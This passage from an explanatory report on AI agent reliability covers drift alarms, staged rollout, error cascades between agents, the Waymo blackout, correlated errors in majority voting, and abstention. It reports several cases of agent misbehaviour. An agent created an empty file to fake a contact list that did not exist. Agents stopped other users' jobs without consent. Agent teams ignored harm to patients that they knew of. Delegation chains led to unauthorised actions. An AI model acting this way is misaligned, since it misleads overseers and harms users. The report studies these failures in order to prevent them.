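| 40 | about 11 months | 8 days |
| 50 | about 2½ years | 10 days |

For comparison, a rule that triggers an alarm whenever a single day's score exceeds 130 would give a false alarm about once every two years, but would take 44 days on average to detect the same rise.

The right threshold depends on how much disruption an alarm causes and how much harm a delay causes. If a clerk needs an hour to investigate each alarm, three a year are a small burden. If each alarm stops all refunds for a day, the owner may prefer to wait longer. False alarms will also be more frequent in real use than the table shows, because one faulty product can bring a week of unusual claims, with similar scores from day to day.

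An alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may be in the customers rather than the agent. Pan and colleagues list errors on *sentinel cases*, fixed test tasks that the owner runs regularly, among the warning signs. Because these tasks never change, a falling score points to the model, the tools or the servers. Separate totals for each server or region also help, because an average across the whole system hides a fault in a small part of it. OpenAI's improved feedback system let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer.

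CUSUM finds changes that persist, so it would do nothing about a single payment of $100,000.

### Pinning, gradual release and retesting

*Version pinning* means requesting one fixed version of a model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. Pinning would protect a company from a change like the GPT-4o update if the provider offered a fixed version. It would not have protected against the server bugs of 2025, which affected models that Anthropic had not replaced. The problems of spring 2026 affected Anthropic's own agent products but not its API, through which other companies' software uses the model, so a company with its own harness would have avoided them. Providers eventually retire old versions, so pinning mostly lets an owner choose when to switch to a newer one.

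The owner can release the new version gradually. Suppose there are 1,000 refunds a day, the new version fails on 3% of them and the old one on 1%, and customers take a week to complain. The owner wants results from 1,000 refunds before deciding, enough to tell about 30 failures from about 10. If the new version handles every refund from the first day, it will have handled 8,000 and failed on about 240 by the time the first day's complaints are in. If it handles only 5% of refunds, the owner waits 27 days for the same evidence, but the new version fails on only about 40. Both versions also serve the same pool of customers in the same weeks, so the owner won't mistake a seasonal change in claims for a change in the model.

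A small release is a weak test for rare failures. At 50 refunds a day, a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 refunds would turn up about once every five and a half years. Small releases can also miss common faults. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first when the bugs of 2025 got through. After the problems of 2026, it promised broader evaluations, gradual release and a waiting period for any change that might make its models less capable.

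After any change, retesting must be broad, and large enough to detect a modest decline. Anthropic tested its instruction about shorter text for several weeks and saw no decline. One test showed a 3% drop only later, when engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 87%, an owner needs nearly 1,800 independent runs of each version. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number, and changing one thing at a time lets the owner tell which change was responsible. Until the results are in, the owner should keep the old version ready to take over, though switching back will not reverse payments the new version has made.

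## How failures spread between agents and connected systems

An agent's mistake can spread to every system that relies on its output. Suppose the refund agent records that a customer has returned a jacket, but the parcel contains a shirt. A stock agent adds the jacket to the inventory, a sales agent sells it to someone else, and a purchasing agent cancels an order for more jackets. All three acted correctly on the record they had. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, calls it a *cascading reliability failure* when one agent produces a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid input.

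### When errors multiply

Suppose n components read each wrong output, and each of them accepts it and produces a wrong output of its own with probability a. Then:

new errors per error = n × a

If n is 5 and a is 0.3, each error causes 1.5 more on average. Those cause 2.25 more, and the tenth round alone adds about 58. If better checks halve a to 0.15, each error causes only 0.75 more and the cascade dies out. The expected total, including the original error, is then:

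expected total = 1 / (1 − n × a) = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

Reducing the number of readers, n, also limits the spread of errors. If a stays at 0.3 and n falls from five to two, each error leads to an average of 0.6 new ones, and the expected total is 2.5 errors.

Cascade sizes vary widely around these averages. When a is 0.15, about 44% of errors stop at the first agent, but about one in 50 causes a cascade of 25 or more. Even when a is 0.3, about a third of cascades die out by chance, so an owner might see several harmless mistakes before one that keeps growing.

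This calculation assumes that readers judge each error independently. Agents that run on the same AI model may instead all accept a mistake or all reject it. If five readers always reacted alike, with a 15% chance of accepting each error, the expected total would still be four, but 85% of errors would spread no further and the rest would mislead all five readers.

### Chains, hubs and dense networks

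Pan and colleagues describe how the connections between agents affect the way they fail. In a chain, each agent passes its work to one other, so errors cannot multiply, but repeated summaries can lose evidence. If each handoff preserves 95% of the important facts, five handoffs preserve about 77%.

In a hub, one coordinator exchanges work with all the other agents. In a team with nine workers, a worker's mistake directly reaches only the coordinator, while a mistake by the coordinator reaches all nine workers. If a, the chance that a mistake misleads an agent who receives it, is 0.3, the coordinator's mistake misleads 2.7 workers on average. The whole team also stops if the coordinator stops.

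In a dense network of ten agents, where each agent reads all the others' work, the other nine see any mistake that one makes. The agents can reinforce one another's errors until they agree on a wrong answer, even though having more agents looks like a safeguard.

Shared files can link many agents to one another even if they rarely exchange messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that the list did not exist. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents ran on models from different companies, so using a mixture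 of models is at best a partial defence against this kind of failure.

### What happens at a handoff

Reid and colleagues identify three conditions that make cascading failures more likely: agents pass work to each other in free-form text, they share a model and therefore its blind spots, and nobody checks the final result against the user's original request.

Free-form messages between agents can omit details that the receiving agent needs. In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request but omits the departure airport and the class of ticket. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have shown the booking agent what was missing, so it could ask.

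The framework also cites Barrak (2025), *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, which tested a three-stage pipeline on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that proposal, and a critic could revise the result. Reid and colleagues report that a flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

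Later agents can also spoil an earlier agent's good work. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone answered 99.2% of Barrak's programming questions correctly. A simple pipeline with Gemini as the planner and GPT-4o as the critic got only 71.7% right, close to GPT-4o's 69.3% alone. A structured handoff, which checked each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format, raised the accuracy of these pipelines to between 98% and 99%.

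The new format may have produced that gain partly by improving the model's reasoning, as well as by stopping errors from spreading at handoffs. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.6% on the same questions in the structured pipeline, while one copy alone scored 53.5%. On logic questions, the format changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that if no stage of a pipeline brings in new information, the pipeline can do no better than an ideal decision-maker with all the original evidence. This is because the ideal decision-maker could carry out every stage itself. An agent that receives only a summary cannot recover what the summary left out.

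Dividing a long task among agents may still help real models, because they are not ideal decision-makers. But the result suggests a test for each additional agent. Pan and colleagues ask whether it adds independent evidence, preserves the source material, performs a meaningful check, or directs reviewers to the most uncertain or serious cases. An agent that only rewrites the previous summary does none of these things.

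As agents delegate tasks, it can also become unclear what was authorised. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. They recommend checking every consequential action against the original authorisation. For example, a payment agent that receives the message "the manager approved this" should look up the approval before acting.

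### When no agent takes responsibility

A team can also fail because each agent leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a perfect choice of 27 patients in 100 to treat would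 cost $1,445 per patient on average.

Teams of agents generally sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. An owner therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

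To find out why, the researchers had another model read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. Most of that reduction came from adjusting for attempts to fix the problem, which suggests that ignoring known harm mattered more than failing to discover it.

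This evidence has weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for them. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Some obvious remedies, including a group chat and reviews by other agents, did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. The most reliable approach was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for the system's safety, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back into the range of single agents in the sepsis task, but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short in the news task.

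Authority is an important part of this remedy. A programming agent that keeps to its own module is often following instructions, and an agent that changes other agents' work on its own initiative can cause new problems. Naming a safety lead gives one agent, rather than all of them, permission to work outside its own module. The study covered only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

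### Agents that serve different people

Coordination is harder still when agents work for different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where users competed for a computing budget, appointments at a clinic, a shared order or booking, or a place in a software release. In all four settings, teams with one agent per user did worse overall than a single coordinator serving everyone.

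In the computing-budget scenarios, a single Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams achieved 30% if their agents could exchange messages and 7% if they could not. Larger teams tended to stall. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often interfered instead, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, despite the harm to users whose jobs were stopped.

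More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and in about 70% with them. Teams without direct messages could still share information through patient notes. In 80% of the cases where messaging teams missed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

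Clearer instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single coordinator's 84.3%. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. In the computing-budget scenarios, adding a team lead helped at every team size. However, the lead becomes a hub, so the whole team depends on its judgement.

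Separate users may need separate agents for privacy, but an owner whose agents all share one goal can often avoid the problem by using fewer agents. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which compared 260 configurations and found that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The systems are also *tightly coupled*, which means that one step quickly follows another, leaving little time to work out what has gone wrong. Small failures can then combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called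 such accidents "normal" because they result from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can add to the danger because they add more parts that can interact.

Other researchers replied by studying *high-reliability organisations*, which run hazardous systems for years with few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin examined several, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited these organisations' safety to constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small failures, and letting the people nearest a problem decide what to do. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew can halt flight operations.

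Neither side has settled the argument. Perrow's claim that accidents will eventually happen is hard to refute because it has no time limit, while a good safety record may be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan found many near misses in the history of American nuclear weapons and concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the evidence favoured Perrow.

An owner of AI agents can use both ideas. Perrow's argument supports adding slack, for instance by holding stock changes until someone has checked them against the warehouse count. The research on high-reliability organisations supports investigating minor failures and giving someone the authority to stop the system.

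### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis from Waymo's large fleet in the city stalled in the streets. The power cut gave many cars the same reason to ask for help at the same time, even though no car had passed a wrong output to another.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how this happened. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The staff advise the cars but do not control them, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

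Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account in January. Two weeks later, the city described the effects on emergency services in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From about noon | Cars encounter dark signals without notable problems |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests climb well above normal and replies slow down |
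| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but crews or emergency workers had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the requests. Waymo's figure counts stops, not cars, although the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

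A queue of cars waiting for remote operators can grow quickly. Waymo has declined to disclose its ratio of operators to cars, but suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Cars hardly wait when 15 requests arrive each minute, but when 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait about 14 minutes.

Stalled cars can also make the queue harder to clear. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may therefore have needed to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith also suggested that a poor method of sorting requests could make delays compound.

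The overload spread to the city's emergency services. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Stalled cars also blocked public transport and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA says its records undercount the disruption because staff were too busy with the emergency to write reports.

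Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the event an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). This fits Waymo's account. A car that stops and asks when it is unsure is being cautious, but the company had not prepared for so many cars to do so at once.

Both sides of the debate about normal accidents could cite this case. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, so a safety measure helped cause the failure, as Perrow would have expected. But there had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during another emergency without getting an effective response. A high-reliability organisation would probably have investigated that failure and tested whether its staff could cope with a larger emergency.

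Waymo told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. It said it can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described further measures, including more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

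Marking a blackout should prevent some traffic jams, but it also reduces human checks on a car's decision to cross. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, although Waymo did not say how many needed human confirmation.

The blackout marker also addresses only one reason many cars might get stuck together. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for a fireworks show (KQED). A broader precaution is to withdraw the cars before they need help. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during flooding in November (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Days later, it paused its San Francisco service ahead of further storms (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

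### Estimating the spread in real systems

The Waymo case is unusually well documented because California requires companies to report long stops by driverless cars, but SFMTA says the city has no access to detailed data on where the stops happened or how long they lasted.

Field data on cascades between software agents is much scarcer. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests and individual cases, such as the invented contact list. These show how errors can spread, but not how often they do in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues say estimating field rates would require records of handoffs, the sources of information, independent checks, the shape of the network, outcomes and exposure.

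An owner can still estimate a, the chance that an agent accepts an error and passes it on, by planting known errors in a test copy of the system and counting how many the next agent passes on. If 30 of 200 are passed on, a is about 0.15, and with five readers each error would cause an average of 0.75 more. But a sample of 200 leaves a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.20, so each error could plausibly cause anywhere from 0.5 to 1 more. The expected total is only two errors at 0.5, but the formula gives no upper limit at 1.

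## Redundancy, voting and shared errors

Engineers install spare copies of a component so that a system keeps working when one copy fails. Two copies are enough if a failure is obvious, as when a pump stops. If a component can return a wrong answer that looks right, a disagreement between two copies doesn't show which one is wrong, so designers often use three and take the majority's answer. An owner can do the same with AI, for example by asking three models whether a refund claim is valid.

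### Majority voting

Suppose each of three voters is wrong about 10% of claims, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when any two voters are wrong, or all three:

probability of a wrong majority = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

This calculation assumes that voters who are wrong all give the same answer. That is always true on a yes-or-no question, but two voters who miscalculate an amount may get different results. If there were ten equally likely wrong amounts, the majority would be wrong only 0.3% of the time. In another 2.5% of cases there would be no majority, and a clerk could decide.

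The rule that combines the votes can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes it as a single point of failure, because adding voters cannot reduce its errors. If the software that counts the votes fails 1% of the time, the whole system fails at least that often.

### Common-cause failure

The voters may share a weakness, such as a misleading sentence in the refund policy that all of them read the same way. Engineers often estimate the effect with a *beta factor*, β, which is the share of each component's failures that strike every copy at once. For three voters:

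probability of a wrong majority ≈ βp + 3q²(1 − q) + q³, where q = (1 − β)p

If the three voters share half of their errors (β = 0.5), all three are wrong together 5% of the time. Separate errors produce a wrong majority another 0.7% of the time, so the majority is wrong about 5.7% of the time.

| Number of voters | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
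| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Six more voters remove almost all the separate errors but none of the shared ones.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known warning about shared errors comes from ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

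Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result once the computer rounds the numbers. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others. They concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

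In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, using many different models, wrote the 48 accepted programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases out of a million, against an expected 115. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

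Across all possible groups of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. However, a single bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. About a third of the groups still failed, nearly always on the same 419 or so inputs, where their programs shared an error.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

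Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models. A tempting wrong option may explain some of the agreement, but shared wrong answers make voting less reliable whatever their cause.

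A simple formula converts the average correlation between voters' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6 votes. Asking one model repeatedly can be worse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. At those correlations, thirty answers are worth 1.1 independent votes if they come from one model and 1.7 if they come from different models.

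An average correlation can also understate how often all the models are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of questions, so no vote among them could have been right on those questions. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicted 0.11%.

Adding weaker voters can lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer from 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

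Choosing diverse models helps to a limited extent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for their diversity. These groups gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs' errors had been independent, the vote would have raised it to about 0.95. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible gain, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. The programs shared more of their errors on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where an independent check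 is most needed.

An owner can measure how much the voters' errors overlap by testing them on past claims with known answers. Suppose each of three voters is wrong on 100 out of 1,000 claims. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 28 claims. If the owner finds that the majority is wrong on 57, the voters probably share about half of their errors.

### Bounding reliability without assuming independence

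In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) looked for a guarantee that holds no matter how agents' errors overlap. They first measured the overlap by giving 6,000 tasks to two copies of one Mistral model, where the second copy received the first's work. The copies failed on 39% and 37% of tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%. Of the tasks where at least one copy failed, both failed on 90%.

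The first copy's mistakes may have caused some of the second's, but the overlap was still about 83% between copies that never saw each other's work. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the association. Whether that model came from the same company or another made no consistent difference.

This overlap makes a backup less useful. It has the opposite effect on a chain in which every agent has to succeed, because the failures fall on fewer tasks. Multiplying the agents' success rates therefore gives the wrong answer in both cases. If nothing is known about the overlap, the chance that all m agents succeed could be as low as:

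lowest possible value = max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1))

If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, each could fail on a different quarter of them. The guaranteed share of tasks on which all four succeed is therefore zero, which is valid but useless as a guarantee.

Bhardwaj and colleagues improve the lower bound on the chance that all agents succeed by measuring how often each agent succeeds, and how often all members of each pair and each group of three succeed on the same task. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 combinations. The researchers use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the probabilities for these combinations that fit the measurements and make it least likely that all four succeed. The true probability of all four succeeding should be no lower than this, whatever the pattern of shared errors. The same method can bound the chance of a wrong majority.

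In a test on 717 tasks, the results for individual agents and pairs guaranteed that all four agents would succeed on at least 25% of tasks. Adding the results for groups of three raised this minimum to 41%. The actual rate was 53%. Most of the gap between 41% and 53% is an allowance for sampling error, because exact measurements would have placed the rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

An owner who can test the complete system should count its successes, which in this example would guarantee about 50%. The method is more useful when the owner has tested only parts of the system together. Either guarantee applies only to the task types, model versions and arrangement of agents in the test.

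Fitting a conventional model of correlation can be worse than having no guarantee. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, a lower limit that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% of trials with 2,000. More data made the estimate more precise but did not correct its error.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works far better when errors are random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, and counted a single wrong move as failure.

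Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The prompt left out the rest of the history, so the model's earlier mistakes could not lead to new ones in the way Sinha and colleagues observed.

For every move, software collected answers until one was ahead of all the others by k votes. If each vote is correct with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, then:

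probability that the correct answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The table assumes that each vote is correct 99.9% of the time.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and queried the model again. Very long answers usually meant the model's reasoning was confused, and about one in ten was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter answers. Discarding suspect answers also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

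With k set to 3, the system made every move correctly, using more than three million calls. One move needed 18 votes because the model often misread which disk was on top of a stack. The correct answer won because it was still the most common. If a wrong answer had been more common, requiring a larger lead would have made that answer more likely to win. When the correct answer has a 40% chance and its only rival has 60%, the rival wins 77% of the time with a required lead of three and 92% with a lead of six.

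### Work that does not divide into simple steps

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, every move had one right answer that software could compare exactly, and nothing irreversible happened during the vote. The model's errors were also close to random. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong in both runs.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish devising a plan from carrying it out, and their main experiment tested only the second. In a small extension, agents also voted on how to divide up multiplication problems. They solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication divides neatly and has exact answers.

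Part of the refund agent's job resembles the puzzle. For example, whether a customer returned a jacket within 30 days has one answer, which follows from two dates. But dividing the job into tiny steps could make it harder to judge whether the customer's account of the damage is credible, because the important clue might be a conflict between a photograph and an earlier message that never appear in the same step.

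Even a few such judgements can limit the reliability of the whole task. Suppose voting makes 990 steps of a 1,000-step task practically perfect, but each of the other ten has a 2% chance of an error that all the voters share. The agent will complete the task only about 82% of the time.

### Checking by a different method

Voting compares answers with one another, while verification checks an answer against an outside standard. In the move that needed 18 votes, the wrong answers placed disk 13 on top of disk 2. A line of ordinary code could have rejected that illegal move without a vote, but the researchers' software checked only the form of the answer.

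| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Errors that most voters do not share | Errors that most voters share |
| Rules, such as "never refund more than the customer paid" | Any answer that breaks a rule | Wrong answers that break no rule |
| Tests of a program | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Faults that appear only on other inputs |
| Mathematical proof about a program | Any departure from the formal specification | Mistakes in the specification or the proof's assumptions |

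Pan and colleagues list independent verification among the controls for networks of agents. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) shows why independence can matter more than the number of reviewers. Suppose each AI reviewer built on the same model misses 10% of faults, and 4.6% of all faults are missed by every one of them. Adding more of these reviewers can't bring the share of missed faults below 4.6%. Combining one of them with a fully independent check that also misses 10% reduces it to 1%.

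A second model is not automatically an independent check. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A model that misunderstands a refund policy may write a faulty program and then write tests that the program passes, so a person should derive the most important tests from the policy itself. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates such software requires.

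### Voting before acting

Voting reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Error-incoherence measures this distinction. A majority vote among three independent runs cuts a random failure rate of 20% to 10.4%, but it does not help an agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks.

The vote also has to come before the action, because a later vote may reveal a mistaken payment but does not reverse it. If three agents can each issue payments, one valid claim may produce three refunds. The agents should therefore only recommend a decision, and a single piece of software should make the payment after the vote.

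The owner can require all the voters to agree before a costly or irreversible action. If three independent voters are each wrong 10% of the time, they are all wrong in only 0.1% of cases, but they disagree on about 27% of claims, which then go to a clerk. If the voters share half of their errors, they agree on the wrong answer at least 5% of the time.

Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This works where stopping is safe and the programs make different mistakes. If both made the same mistake, their results would match and the comparison would not turn the signals red.

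## Abstention, run-time monitors and fallback modes

The railway near Gothenburg could always respond safely to doubt by turning its signals red. The owner of an AI agent also needs ways to stop a failure before it takes effect. The agent can decline cases it is unsure about, which is called *abstention*. A separate run-time monitor can block actions that look dangerous. A simpler, better-understood fallback mode can take over while there is still time to recover.

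### Acting only when confident

An agent that abstains handles a case only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and passes every other case to a person. The share of cases it handles is its *coverage*. Suppose the refund agent has to state its confidence before each payment, and the owner checks its decisions on 1,000 past claims with known answers:

| Confidence needed to act | Claims handled | Wrong decisions | Error rate among claims handled | Correct decisions sent to the clerk |
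|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 80% | 750 | 30 | 4.0% | 180 |
| 90% | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 315 |
| 95% | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 506 |

A threshold of 90% prevents 85 of the 100 mistakes, but the clerk has to look at 400 claims, including 315 that the agent already had right.

If the confidence score separated right from wrong decisions perfectly, the agent would abstain only on its mistakes. The smallest share of cases it could refer would then be:

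minimum share referred = (current error rate − target error rate) / (1 − target error rate)

The refund agent would have to refer at least 8.2% of all claims to cut its error rate on the claims it handles from 10% to 2%. In the table, it has to refer between 40% and 60%, because its confidence doesn't predict its mistakes well. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives this minimum and applies it to models that pick out names in text. For a target error rate of 10%, a model with 72 billion parameters and an average error of 24% has to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases, and one with 3 billion parameters and an average error of 42% has to abstain on at least 35.6%. Agents' confidence was also a weak predictor of their mistakes in the Princeton tests, so owners should expect to refer many more cases than the minimum.

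*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) measured the trade-off between wrong answers and declined questions in eleven models. One version of its method, in which a model questions its own answer before committing to it, reduced wrong answers by about a third (4.2 percentage points) and declined 12.3% of questions. If abstention accounts for the whole reduction, the models would have answered about two-thirds of the declined questions correctly.

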